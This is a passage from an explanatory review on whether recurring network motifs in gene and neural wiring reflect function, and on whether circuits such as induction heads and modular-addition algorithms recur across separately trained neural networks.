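The counts of different patterns are not independent either. Ginoza and Mugler (2010), in *Network motifs come in sets*, noticed that only four three-node patterns occur in the *E. coli* network, and that three of them have Z-scores almost exactly opposite to that of the feed-forward loop. The swap described earlier shows why. It replaces X → Z and V → W with X → W and V → Z. If X → Y and Y → Z are the only other edges, the feed-forward loop disappears and three open patterns take its place:

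- a chain, X → Y → Z;
- a fork, Y ← X → W;
- a shared target, Y → Z ← V.

The four Z-scores therefore provide nearly the same information. Ginoza and Mugler add that *E. coli* still has far more feed-forward loops than random networks do, and that the number of bi-fans did not correlate particularly strongly with the number of any other pattern.

They called these correlations artefacts of the randomisation algorithm. Fodor and colleagues disagree, and show that correlations can arise even when the sampling is perfectly uniform. A short argument for *E. coli* supports them. A node with out-degree k has k(k − 1)/2 pairs of outgoing edges. The network has no two-way edges, so the two targets in each pair are either unconnected, which makes a fork, or joined by one edge, which makes a feed-forward loop. Shuffling preserves every node's out-degree, so

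forks + feed-forward loops = constant

Each extra loop means one fewer fork. Holding degrees fixed causes this correlation, so a better sampling algorithm could not remove it.

The same bookkeeping helps explain why Fodor and colleagues also warn that a pattern's count and its *concentration* can give opposite results. Concentration, which some software reports instead of count, is a pattern's share of all connected patterns of the same size. Suppose a network has 80 forks, 10 chains, 10 shared targets and no loops, so forks make up 80% of its patterns. Rewiring it to create 5 feed-forward loops uses up 5 of each open pattern. The number of forks falls to 75, but the total falls to 90, so the forks' concentration rises to 83%. Fodor and colleagues constructed a network in which a pattern can be a motif by one measure only if it is unusually rare by the other.

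Comparison with random networks has further problems for metabolic networks, which link the chemicals in a cell through its reactions. Suppose each node is a chemical, and an edge runs from each ingredient of a reaction to each product. A reaction with two ingredients and two products then has four edges, which form a bi-fan. An edge swap breaks up the bi-fan and may leave a network that corresponds to no possible set of reactions. The real network would then have more bi-fans than the random ones because of how reactions are drawn as edges.

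Beber, Fretter and colleagues (2012), in *Artefacts in statistical analyses of network motifs*, set out a general framework for artefacts in motif analysis and applied it to metabolic networks. *Stability from Structure*, another study of metabolism, found that changing the null model changed the results significantly. When the random networks preserved only the numbers of nodes and edges, many Z-scores were infinite. This happens when a pattern's count is the same in every random network, so its standard deviation is zero.

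### Fitting all the patterns at once

One repair replaces shuffling with a statistical model of the network. In an *exponential random graph model*, researchers choose a list of structural features, such as edges, hubs, two-step paths and triangles, and fit a weight θ for each:

probability of a network ∝ exp(θ₁ × count₁ + θ₂ × count₂ + …)

A weight of zero means a feature is about as common as the rest of the model predicts. If a feature has a weight of 0.7, an edge that completes one more copy of it has about twice the odds of existing (e⁰·⁷ ≈ 2), provided it changes no other count. Because researchers fit all the weights together, they don't have to assume that the counts are independent.

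Stivala and Lomi (2021), in *Testing biological network motif significance with exponential random graph models*, fitted these models to the *E. coli* and yeast networks from 2002. The weight for feed-forward triangles was 2.9 in *E. coli* (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 5.0) and 2.3 in yeast (0.5 to 4.1). Neither interval includes zero, so the feed-forward loop is still over-represented in both networks under these models.

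Models that use raw triangle counts usually fail to converge, so Stivala and Lomi used a version in which additional triangles on the same edge count for less. A positive weight in this version means that when X regulates Y and Y regulates Z, a direct edge from X to Z is more likely than the rest of the model predicts. This differs slightly from a surplus of loops, but the fitted models also reproduced the number of loops in both networks.

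Stivala and Lomi tested the bi-fan differently, by leaving it out of their model and simulating 100 networks with the fitted version. Both real networks had far more bi-fans than the simulated ones. The simulated networks had realistic numbers of feed-forward loops, so the surplus of loops doesn't explain the surplus of bi-fans.

Some biologists had proposed that the feedback loop was an "anti-motif", a pattern that occurs less often than chance would predict. *E. coli* has none, but the simulated networks also had few or none, so the loop's absence needs no special explanation.

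These models can also account for location, the subject of Artzy-Randrup and colleagues' main complaint. In a network of human proteins that bind to one another, Stivala and Lomi added a term for pairs found in the same part of the cell. Such pairs did interact more often, but the weight for triangles only fell from 1.70 to 1.69. The check is incomplete because only 53% of the proteins had a recorded location. The spatial objection was first raised about the worm *C. elegans*, but Stivala and Lomi couldn't test it there because they couldn't fit a model with triangles to the male worm's wiring.

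### Choosing the null model by compression

Bénichou, Masson and Vestergaard (2023), in *Compression-based inference of network motif sets*, let the data choose among several null models. Their method rests on the fact that any regularity in a network allows a shorter description of it. They measure the total length in bits:

total length = bits to describe the model + bits to describe the network, given the model

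The first term rises as the model becomes more complicated, and the second falls as the model fits better. A motif therefore has to save more bits in the second term than it adds to the first.

They consider four null models. The simplest fixes only the numbers of nodes and edges, and another also fixes every node's in- and out-degree. The other two are versions of these that also account for two-way connections. With each model, the algorithm searches for patterns of three to five nodes that shorten the description further. It replaces a copy of the pattern with a single marked node, then adds the bits needed to record how the copy's members connect to the rest of the network.

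The nervous system of *C. elegans*, for example, has 309 neurons and 2,955 edges in the dataset used. Listing the edges individually takes about 6.4 bits per edge. A five-node *clique*, in which every neuron connects to every other in both directions, has 20 edges and so takes about 129 bits to list. Specifying that pattern from the roughly 9,600 candidates takes only about 13 bits, and this is done just once, however many copies the network contains. Dense patterns therefore save the most bits, as long as recording their outside connections doesn't take too many.

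Bénichou and colleagues first tried the compression method on random networks they had generated from each of the four null models, so any motif it found would be a false alarm. It picked the right null model each time and found no motifs. The standard test found almost none when it used the null model that had generated the network, but it reported spurious motifs when it used the wrong one.

They then applied the method to the wiring of real nervous systems. They found no motifs in the head ganglia of *C. elegans*, the worm's brain, in any of eight datasets ranging from hatching to adulthood. A null model with degrees and two-way connections gave the shortest description each time. Using motifs shortened the description by 286 bits for the worm's whole nervous system, which includes more sensory and motor neurons, and by 28,793 bits for the brain of a fruit fly larva. In simulations, network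 size had little effect on whether the method detected a motif, so the small size of the head ganglia probably doesn't explain the negative result.

The most common patterns were cliques of three and five neurons, each present in about half of the datasets. But local wiring would tend to produce cliques of neighbouring neurons, and none of the four null models includes distance. The method protects against a poor choice of null model only among those on its list, so Artzy-Randrup and colleagues could raise their original objection to the cliques too.

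Fodor and colleagues proposed another repair, *anchored motifs*. They count a pattern separately for each node that can occupy a chosen position in it, because they can reliably calculate the distributions of these smaller counts. So far they have done this only for three-node patterns and a simple null model. Motif analysis of the worm continues. In *Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network*, Szilagyi, Gulyas and colleagues (2026) distinguish positive from negative connections and report positive feed-forward loops and negative feedback loops.

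### Significant compared with what

The count of 40 feed-forward loops in the *E. coli* network was undisputed. Researchers disagreed about what to compare it with, and each comparison supports a different claim. *E. coli* has more loops than random networks with the same degrees, and its two-step paths close more often than expected from its hubs. Neither result rules out a growth process that produces loops without selecting them, because neither null model includes such a process. *The Epistemology of Causal Selection*, a philosophical study of this research, concludes that biologists need to know a gene network's evolutionary history to identify the causal patterns that explain how cells behave.

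The claim that the feed-forward loop is a motif is therefore incomplete without a list of the properties that the random networks share with the real one. Any property missing from that list could still explain the surplus of loops. Counting loops also cannot show whether they do anything useful for the cell.

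## The feed-forward loop and the bi-fan: from frequency to function

The arabinose system in *E. coli* shows how a feed-forward loop could be useful to a cell. When the cell runs out of glucose, its preferred sugar, the level of a small molecule called cAMP rises and activates the protein Crp (X). Crp switches on the gene for AraC (Y), and the genes for digesting arabinose (Z) need both proteins at once, an arrangement called an *AND gate*. All three edges are activating, so the direct path from X to Z and the indirect path through Y push Z in the same direction, which makes the loop *coherent*.

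The AND gate makes the response depend on how long the signal lasts. Suppose that arabinose is present throughout, that Y covers half the remaining distance to its maximum every 20 minutes while X is active, and that Z needs Y to be at 50% of its maximum. After t minutes of signal,

Y = maximum × (1 − 2^(−t/20))

A 10-minute pulse of cAMP raises Y to only 29% of its maximum before X switches off, so Z never starts. During a 60-minute pulse, Y reaches Z's activation threshold of 50% after 20 minutes, and Z is active for the remaining 40. Z stops as soon as the pulse ends because X is inactive, even though Y is still at 88%. The loop filters out brief signals but responds late to lasting ones. If the threshold were 75%, the delay would be 40 minutes.

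With an *OR gate*, where either X or Y is enough to activate Z, the same wiring puts the delay at the other end:

| Length of signal | Z active with AND gate | Z active with OR gate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | never | minutes 0 to 10 |
| 60 minutes | minutes 20 to 60 | minutes 0 to 76 |

The extra 16 minutes are the time Y takes to decay from 88% to 50%, if it halves every 20 minutes. A loop like this responds to every pulse but keeps going through short interruptions.

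Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon (2003), in *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*, tested the AND-gate prediction in living bacteria. They added or removed cAMP and tracked the activity of the arabinose genes with a fluorescent protein. They compared these genes with the genes for digesting lactose, which respond to cAMP without such a loop. The arabinose genes switched on about 20 minutes late but switched off without a delay. Stray pulses of cAMP last about that long when the bacteria move between growth conditions.

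The arabinose and lactose genes may differ in more than the loop, so experiments that alter a loop directly are stronger evidence. The genes for the bacterium's flagella, the filaments it swims with, belong to a loop that behaves like the OR-gate version. They stay active for about an hour after the signal stops, and deleting the gene for Y removes this delay. Mangan, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2006), in *The Incoherent Feed-forward Loop Accelerates the Response-time of the gal System*, studied a loop that controls galactose digestion, in which X activates Z and Y represses it. The galactose genes responded about three times as fast as the lactose genes, and the speed-up disappeared when a mutation stopped Y from binding.

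The three loops produce a late start, a late stop and a fast start. They look identical in the diagrams behind the 2002 motif counts, which leave out the gate and whether each edge activates or represses. It is more certain that the delays occur than that they benefit the cell, and *The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits* (2026) still describes their biological importance as a hypothesis.

### One wiring, many behaviours

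Many biologists nevertheless assign each motif a function. A review, *Network hypermotifs in biological systems* (2026), describes motifs as having distinct information-processing roles. Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006) had argued against this view in *Network motifs: structure does not determine function*, using the bi-fan, in which X and Y each regulate both Z and W.

Ingram and colleagues found bi-fans in yeast with several combinations of activating and repressing edges. They modelled five variants with the same rate constants and tested each with steady inputs, simultaneous one-hour pulses and one pulse after another. With steady inputs, one variant passed its two inputs straight through to its two outputs. Another acted as an AND gate and a third as an OR gate, although both had the same edges, all activating. They concluded that the bi-fan has no characteristic behaviour.

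They had built the two kinds of gate into the model, so the difference in outputs is unsurprising, and they acknowledge that most of the variation was to be expected. But a count of bi-fans doesn't include which gate each one has, so a biologist can't use it to predict how a given bi-fan will behave.

Payne and Wagner (2015), in *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits*, examined every possible circuit of three genes in a simpler model, where each gene is either on or off. Each gene has a rule that gives its next state for each of the eight combinations of the three genes' current states. There are 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sets of rules, which correspond to 104 different wirings. They ran every set from all eight starting states, and defined a function as a starting state paired with the steady state it leads to, or a combination of such pairs.

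Every wiring had at least 12 functions, and the median was 994. The feed-forward loop had 64, but this doesn't show that it is versatile, because three genes with no connections also had 64. In both cases, each set of rules leads to a single steady state from every starting point, and eight starting states times eight possible end states makes 64 pairs. This definition of function leaves out timing, so it can't distinguish a circuit that filters brief pulses from one that doesn't. The result is a good reason not to infer a circuit's steady states from its wiring, but it has little bearing on the arabinose experiment.

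Wiring mattered more when a circuit had to do several things. On average, 89% of the wirings could produce a given pair of start and end states, but only 42% could produce a given combination of two pairs.

In their reply, Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, used the same 104 wirings but asked only how a circuit settles, whatever states it settles into. An on/off circuit always ends up in a steady state or a repeating cycle. The starting states that lead to the same end form a *basin*. If sᵢ is the fraction of all states in basin i, then

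basin entropy = −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ

A feed-forward loop always has one basin containing all eight states, so its entropy is zero, and it never cycles. The states of a three-gene feedback loop can divide into several basins, and the loop can cycle in two, three or six steps. One such loop has basins of one, one, three and three states, which gives an entropy of 1.26.

Ahnert and Fink then looked at how common the 13 connected three-node patterns are in four real networks. Patterns with high basin entropy or many possible cycle lengths tended to be rare. To reduce the effect of the number of edges, they compared the changes from one pattern to the next in a standard ordering. Changes in frequency had a correlation of −0.79 with changes in entropy and −0.82 with changes in the number of possible cycle lengths.

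Prill, Iglesias and Levchenko had reached a similar conclusion in *Dynamic Properties of Network Motifs Contribute to Biological Network Organization* (2005), using a model with continuous activity levels. They calculated the probability that each pattern returns smoothly to its steady state after a small disturbance, across many possible connection strengths. The probability was 1 for patterns without feedback and about 0.2 for the three-node feedback loop, and the more stable patterns were more common in real networks.

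So structure does limit what a circuit can do. But a simple chain, X → Y → Z, also has no feedback, and it gets the same perfect scores for entropy and stability as the feed-forward loop. These results may explain why feedback patterns are rare, but they don't show what the extra edge from X to Z is for.

### By-products of growth

Even a pattern with a useful behaviour may be common for some other reason. In 1979, the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin compared features of this kind to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces that form wherever a dome rests on rounded arches. Artists decorated the spaces, but they would have been there anyway. Solé and Valverde asked in 2006 whether network motifs are spandrels too, a by-product of the way genomes grow by copying genes and rewiring them. Some researchers have since made the same comparison for transformer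 circuits.

Cordero and Hogeweg argued in the same year that feed-forward loops are a side effect of genome evolution. Xiong, Lancaster and colleagues (2019), in *Feed-forward regulation adaptively evolves via dynamics rather than topology*, accept that gene duplication enriches networks for feed-forward loops in general, but point out that nobody had shown this for the all-activating type.

Yeast is a good place to look for such side effects because an ancestor's whole genome duplicated about 100 million years ago, leaving pairs of genes of the same age. Both copies of a duplicated transcription factor initially bind the same targets, so a single duplication can create many bi-fans.

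Ward and Thornton (2007), in *Evolutionary Models for Formation of Network Motifs and Modularity*, found 442 pairs of yeast transcription factors that shared many more targets than expected. These pairs accounted for 68% of the network's bi-fans, and the genome duplication alone could explain almost a fifth of those bi-fans. Copying is only part of the explanation, though, because many of the pairs were unrelated factors.

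Adding one edge between the two regulators in a set of bi-fans creates a set of feed-forward loops. If X and Y share 40 targets and a mutation lets X regulate Y, 40 loops appear. In yeast, 43 pairs of regulators with such an edge contained 1,773 loops, or 61% of the total. That is about 41 loops per pair, so counting loops greatly overestimates how often they evolved.

Ward and Thornton still saw signs of selection. When they shuffled only the edges between transcription factors and left the other targets in place, the real network still had more loops than the shuffled versions. An edge between two factors was also more likely if they shared many targets, even after accounting for how many targets the first one had. This suggests the edges are not random. But selection for any kind of coordination between factors with shared targets could produce the same pattern, whether or not it involved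 filtering.

Duplication may explain larger structures as well. *In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular Structures in Protein Networks* (Wang and Zhang, 2007) divided yeast's network of interacting proteins into densely connected clusters. Sharing a function accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation in whether two proteins belonged to the same cluster. In simulations, gene duplication produced clusters without any selection for them.

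Solé later took a position between function and by-product. Each edge of a feed-forward loop can activate or repress, which makes eight types, and two are much more common than the rest in *E. coli* and yeast. Widder, Solé and Macía (2012), in *Evolvability of feed-forward loop architecture biases its abundance in transcription networks*, proposed that the common types balance doing one thing reliably with being able to do many. Their scores for this balance correlated with each type's abundance at 0.91 in *E. coli* and 0.94 in yeast.

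However, one of the two common types ranks second only because Widder and colleagues dropped a minus sign. Their score uses *kurtosis*, a measure of how sharply peaked a distribution is, which runs from −3.33 for the most flexible type to 6 for the most specialised, with a midpoint of about 1.3. This type has a kurtosis of −1.72, well towards the flexible end, but without the minus sign it sits close to the midpoint. With the sign restored, it falls to sixth place. The two common types also did best in the simulations of mutation, which don't depend on this step. Their behaviour changed most readily as mutations accumulated.

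### Evolving the null model

Shuffled networks can rule out by-products only if researchers build every non-adaptive influence on the network into the shuffle. Xiong and colleagues consider this nearly impossible, so they simulated evolution with and without selection for filtering and compared the resulting networks.

Each simulated cell began with three genes for activators, three for repressors and one *effector* gene, whose protein largely determined the cell's fitness. Each gene had a random regulatory sequence of 150 DNA letters. A transcription factor could bind wherever its own eight-letter sequence occurred, and more weakly where one or two letters differed. An external signal acted as an additional activator. The effector gene needed two activators bound at once, so it had an AND gate if those two had to be different activators.

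Mutations could change regulatory sequences, which sequences transcription factors recognised, and how strongly the factors bound. They could also duplicate or delete genes, turn activators into repressors, and alter how fast the cell made or broke down a gene's products. Genes in the model were active in random bursts, as real genes are, with rates taken mostly from yeast.

Xiong and colleagues tested each mutant in two environments. In one, the signal came on and stayed on, and the effector protein was beneficial. In the other, the signal lasted only 10 minutes and the protein was harmful. A mutant replaced the current genotype if it had higher average fitness over 200 noisy trials per environment, and a full run had 50,000 replacements.

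Accidental connections are common in this model. The probability that a random eight-letter sequence differs from a factor's preferred one in exactly two places is

28 × 0.25⁶ × 0.75² ≈ 0.0038

A regulatory sequence has 137 possible binding positions, each in two orientations, so by chance it will contain about 0.0038 × 274 ≈ 1 weak binding site for a given factor. Loops can therefore arise without selection for them.

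Under selection for filtering, AND-gated loops were common in the runs that reached high fitness but not in those that got stuck at low fitness. Xiong and colleagues compared these results with three controls:

- no selection, so that every mutation took over;
- no brief signals, so that the signal either stayed on or stayed off;
- harmless brief signals, so that a cell paid only the cost of making unnecessary protein.

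AND-gated loops evolved much less often in all three. The loops that evolved there tended to lack an AND gate, and most of them were no longer counted when Xiong and colleagues ignored weak binding sites.

The controls estimate P(R | not U), the chance of seeing the pattern if the proposed explanation is false. In this model, loops also turn up in the controls, so finding one is poor evidence of selection for filtering, though finding one with an AND gate and strong binding sites is much better evidence.

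Xiong and colleagues also checked that the evolved loops did the filtering. In 25 successful runs, they broke the AND gate by adding one binding site to the effector gene, so that one kind of activator was enough to switch it on. The cells then responded slightly better to lasting signals but lost more fitness by responding to brief ones.

### Why a diamond appeared

In real cells, a signal may reach its target genes only through other transcription factors. When Xiong and colleagues kept the signal from binding directly to the effector gene, AND-gated loops still evolved in the fittest runs, along with a pattern the researchers hadn't set out to find, the *diamond*. In a diamond, the signal activates two factors, and both activate the effector. This is the same wiring as the bi-parallel, one of the motifs in the *C. elegans* network.

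The two paths through a diamond have the same number of steps, so the wiring doesn't make one slower than the other. In the evolved diamonds, the paths differed in speed because the cell broke one factor down quickly, so its level plateaued early, while the other factor took longer to build up. *Nonlinear delay differential equations and their application to modeling biological network motifs* (2021) likewise attributes the main behaviours of the feed-forward loop to a difference in delay between its two paths and to the gate where they meet. A diamond can therefore do the same job as a feed-forward loop, but it could not do it in this way if its two factors were equally slow.

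AND-gated diamonds evolved even more often in controls without brief external signals. AND-gated loops did not evolve in those controls when weak binding sites were excluded. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the diamonds were filtering noise from inside the cell, since random bursts can produce a transcription factor when there is no signal. In a diamond, both factors have to appear by accident before the effector switches on, whereas in a loop one accident can cause the other, because the fast factor activates the slow one. Suppose each factor appears by accident 5% of the time. Independent accidents coincide only 0.25% of the time, but if the fast factor switches on the slow one half the times it appears by accident, both are present at least 2.5% of the time. The longer delay in a loop may also be too great a disadvantage when there are no external pulses to filter.

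When Xiong and colleagues broke the AND gates of these diamonds, fitness fell in the environment where the effector was harmful. The diamonds were therefore useful, even though they had evolved in a control. A control rules out only the kind of selection it removes, so a pattern that still evolves in the control may be an adaptation to something else.

Diamonds are not over-represented in the transcription networks of bacteria or yeast. Xiong and colleagues point out that this may depend on where biologists draw the network's boundary. An external signal is not a transcription factor, so a map containing only transcription factors and their targets would leave out the top of the diamond.

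The simulations show that selection for filtering can produce AND-gated loops, and that the modelled mutations rarely produce them without it, but they can't show that the loops in *E. coli* evolved this way. In 2012, Warmflash, François and Siggia ran a simulation that also let proteins interact directly. Selection for a delayed start and a rapid stop produced no feed-forward loops, and two other circuits did better. Xiong and colleagues reply that one of these circuits was essentially an AND-gated loop, and that the other had an unfair advantage because the simulation didn't penalize it for constantly making a protein.

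### Types and instances

The simulations are about a type of wiring, while the arabinose experiment is about one instance of that type. A type can be over-represented even if many of its instances do nothing as a unit, and a rare type can have instances that do important work.

Camas and Poyatos (2008), in *What Determines the Assembly of Transcriptional Network Motifs in Escherichia coli?*, asked which feed-forward loops are surprising. Their version of the *E. coli* network had 232 loops, including 119 in which both X and Y were hubs with at least ten target operons. Two hubs are likely to share some targets by chance, and if one regulates the other, every shared target completes a loop. Chance overlap, or gene duplication in the case of one pair, could explain 73 of the 119. In contrast, the number of targets shared by the two hubs in the flagella system was more than 10 standard deviations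 above the average for shuffled networks.

In another 74 loops, Y regulated at most four operons. Some of these could be by-products too, because neighbouring genes can share regulatory DNA and duplicated genes can inherit it. Setting those aside left 25 loops, and Crp was the X in 20 of them. In these loops, Crp typically responds to the absence of glucose and Y to the presence of a particular alternative. AraC, for example, controls the genes for digesting arabinose and for two unrelated transporters that bring it into the cell. Selection for this combination of signals could plausibly explain why several loops share the same X and Y.

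A loop that chance could explain may still be useful. Camas and Poyatos note that some form of selection must be maintaining its edges, since mutations would otherwise tend to remove them. But each edge could be useful on its own, even if forming a loop adds no benefit. To test whether the loop itself helps, researchers have to alter a particular loop and measure the result, as they did for the flagella and galactose loops.

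Instances of one type of subcircuit can also have different functions in the same network. *Modularity, criticality, and evolvability of a developmental gene regulatory network* (2019) examines the gap genes, which help lay out the body plan of fly embryos. The network doesn't split into separate clusters, but the researchers divided it into subcircuits by their dynamics. The subcircuits all had the same regulatory structure, but they consisted of different genes, drove different aspects of the network's behaviour, and differed in how sensitive they were to changes in the interactions between their genes.

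## Induction heads and modular addition: the same mechanism in separately trained models

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presented a speculative claim, called universality, that similar features and circuits form in different models. The evidence came from image-recognition networks. Neurons that respond to curves appeared in four different architectures, as did neurons that respond where coarse texture meets fine texture.

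They described this evidence as anecdotal and cautioned that two neurons can be highly correlated without detecting the same thing. For example, a neuron that detects fur and one that detects dogs' bodies will be active on many of the same photographs. A better test would identify several features in each network and then check whether the same pattern of weights connects them.

Based on the hypothesis, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* proposed finding the important features and circuits by looking for the universal ones. This works only if the mechanisms that recur across models are also the ones that matter within each model.

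### How an induction head works

The best-known candidate in language models is the induction head. Suppose that a text mentions "Mrs Finch" and that the word "Mrs" later appears again. If each word is one token, the mechanism has three steps:

1. At "Finch", a *previous-token head* in an early layer attends one position back and adds to the residual stream the information that the preceding token was "Mrs".
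2. At the second "Mrs", an induction head in a later layer attends to positions that follow an earlier "Mrs". The information from step 1 lets it find "Finch".
3. The induction head copies the identity of that token to the current position, which raises the logit for "Finch".

The same steps work for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so the model doesn't need to have seen "Mrs Finch" in training. The second head depends on the output of the first, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers.

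Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, searched for induction heads in 34 transformers. They showed each model a random sequence of tokens twice and counted a head as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had come next the first time and raised that token's logit. This test identifies heads by their behaviour. The two-head mechanism behind that behaviour is much harder to confirm from the weights of large models with MLP blocks, so finding induction heads in many large models shows that the behaviour recurs but only suggests that the mechanism does.

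### How much the heads explain

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are responsible for most *in-context learning*, meaning that a model predicts later tokens better because it has seen the earlier ones. They measured it as the difference in the model's loss, a penalty for poor predictions, between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training. At 0.4, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50 (e⁰·⁴ ≈ 1.5, as a geometric average). Induction heads formed in the same window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training.

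Olsson and colleagues suggested that this correlation could have a common cause. At that point in training, the models may have been learning to combine layers in general, which would let induction heads and several other mechanisms form at once.

One of their experiments bears on this. A head chooses where to attend by matching a *query* vector from the current position with a *key* vector from each earlier position. They changed the architecture so that each key also carried information about the token before it:

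new key at position j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

The model learns the value of s, between 0 and 1, for each head. With this change, a single layer is enough for an induction head. One-layer models then became able to learn in context, which they otherwise barely do, and deeper models gained this ability earlier in training. A one-layer model has no earlier attention layer to build on, so a general ability to combine layers can't explain its improvement.

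They also ablated heads in the smaller models. In small models without MLP blocks, almost all in-context learning depended on the induction heads. They had no ablations for their largest models, and they graded their own evidence accordingly:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP blocks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
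| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

Later studies give stronger evidence that induction heads recur across models than that in-context copying depends on them. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measured induction in eight small models. The best head in each scored between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 expected for a random head. The researchers then ablated that head and, separately, each of 24 random heads, and measured the damage to in-context copying. Ablating the induction head did significantly more damage in three models from the OPT and Pythia families, but its effect was weak or insignificant in the GPT-2 family.

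Other induction heads may have compensated in GPT-2, since the test removed only one. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) leaves fewer substitutes by ablating the most induction-like 2% of heads in every layer, comparing them with an equal number of random heads. It also cautions against treating a high induction score as proof that a model relies on the head. In *Reading Without a Reader*, ablating the MLP block in the same layer did at least as much damage as ablating the head, though the block is a much larger part of the model.

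*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose output represents the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. Few heads belonged to both sets, and ablations indicated that the function-vector heads contributed more to learning from examples. Olsson and colleagues had instead measured the improvement in predicting ordinary text, so both results could be right. "In-context learning" covers several abilities, and a head that recurs in every model may be central to only some of them.

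### The same job in different heads

Researchers can keep the architecture and data fixed and retrain a model from a different *random seed*, which determines its starting weights. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked previous-token heads, the first half of the induction mechanism, across several seeds of the Pythia models. The heads developed at similar times in training but in different places. In the smallest model (14 million parameters), they tended to appear in layer 3 or layer 4. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found that second-layer heads in a two-layer transformer responded to repeated patterns in a highly regular way across four seeds.

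Other heads are less reproducible. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) retrained small transformers up to 50 times each. They paired each head in one copy with the head in the same layer of another copy whose attention pattern was most similar on the same prompts, then averaged the similarity of these pairs over all the copies. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth.

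These scores need a baseline, because attention patterns can match by chance. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token has one option, the second has two, and so on. If two heads each attend from every token to a single random option, the expected similarity over a prompt of n tokens is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n

Bali and colleagues found that the stability of attention heads fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Chance alone would produce some of that fall, because the similarity expected by chance drops from 0.46 for 5 tokens to 0.09 for 50. They also found that heads in the early and late layers resemble the other heads in their own layer, which makes it easier to find a good match in another copy of the network. The middle layers may look unstable partly because their heads are more distinctive.

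Even so, they found that in the deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to be more important to the model than the stable heads beside them. A researcher who kept only the heads that recur in every copy would therefore discard some of the most important ones.

The heads that perform a function can also change within a single training run. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 began copying names to the output after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model remained good at the indirect-object task, in which the repeated name is the wrong answer.

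To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out three steps from the finished model. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this to steer attention away from it, and the last group promotes the remaining name or suppresses the repeated one. For each step they calculated a ratio:

importance = effect of ablating the proposed heads / effect of ablating every component that could influence that step

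The researchers chose the heads afresh at each checkpoint by their behaviour, so the ratio could stay high even if different heads produced the effect. It was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, with no dramatic shift when heads changed function. The selection rule ensured that each group contained suitable heads, but not that those heads would account for most of the effect. The result is therefore good evidence that an algorithm can persist when the components that implement it change. The Jaccard index between two checkpoints would have missed this, because it measures overlap and falls whenever one head replaces another.

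The ratios were also high in larger Pythia models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, although the 160-million-parameter model lacked one type of head that the others used to detect repetition. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that all these models share an architecture, a training set and a training procedure. The similar results show that the algorithm doesn't depend on size, but models built or trained differently might use a different algorithm.

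### Adding numbers on a circle

Small networks trained on a single mathematical task allow a more controlled test, because researchers can work out the whole algorithm each one uses. A common task is *modular addition*, which works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12).

A network can do this by turning each number into an angle. On a clock face, each hour is 30°, so 10 and 3 become 300° and 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the angle for 1. Steps of 150° work too. Then 10 and 3 become 60° and 90°, and their sum is 150°, which is again the angle for 1. In general, for addition mod n, the network can use any suitable whole number k, called a *frequency*, and give each candidate answer c the score

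score = cos(2πk(a + b − c) / n)

The score is highest when c is the correct sum.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, showed that the algorithm for modular addition is a special case of a more general one. Modular addition is a *group operation*, a rule for combining two elements of a set into a third. Another example is applying two rearrangements of five objects in sequence. The general algorithm turns each element into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. The ways of assigning matrices to elements are called *representations*, and for modular addition they correspond to the frequencies.

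Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each, and found the algorithm in all of them. Ablation supported this reading. One network composed permutations of five objects with almost no loss. When the researchers removed the part of its neurons' activity that encoded the product in its main representation, the loss rose to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 from guessing randomly among the 120 answers. Removing the parts that encoded each input on its own made no difference.

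But the choice and number of representations varied from seed to seed, even with the same architecture and data, and the order in which the networks learned them was only partly predictable. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their results supported weak universality (the same algorithm) but not strong universality (the same features and circuits).

The number of parts two networks share depends on the level at which a researcher compares them. Addition mod 113 has 56 distinct frequencies. If two networks each used five picked at random, they would share fewer than one on average (5 × 5 / 56 ≈ 0.45). Comparing their features would suggest that the networks had nothing in common, although both ran the same algorithm.

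### Clocks and pizzas

Two different mechanisms can also be mistaken for the same one. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) reports two algorithms in networks trained on addition mod 59, both of which begin by placing the numbers on a circle. The *clock* algorithm adds the angles, as described above, which requires the network to multiply values from the two inputs. The *pizza* algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by determining which line, or thin pizza slice, contains the midpoint.

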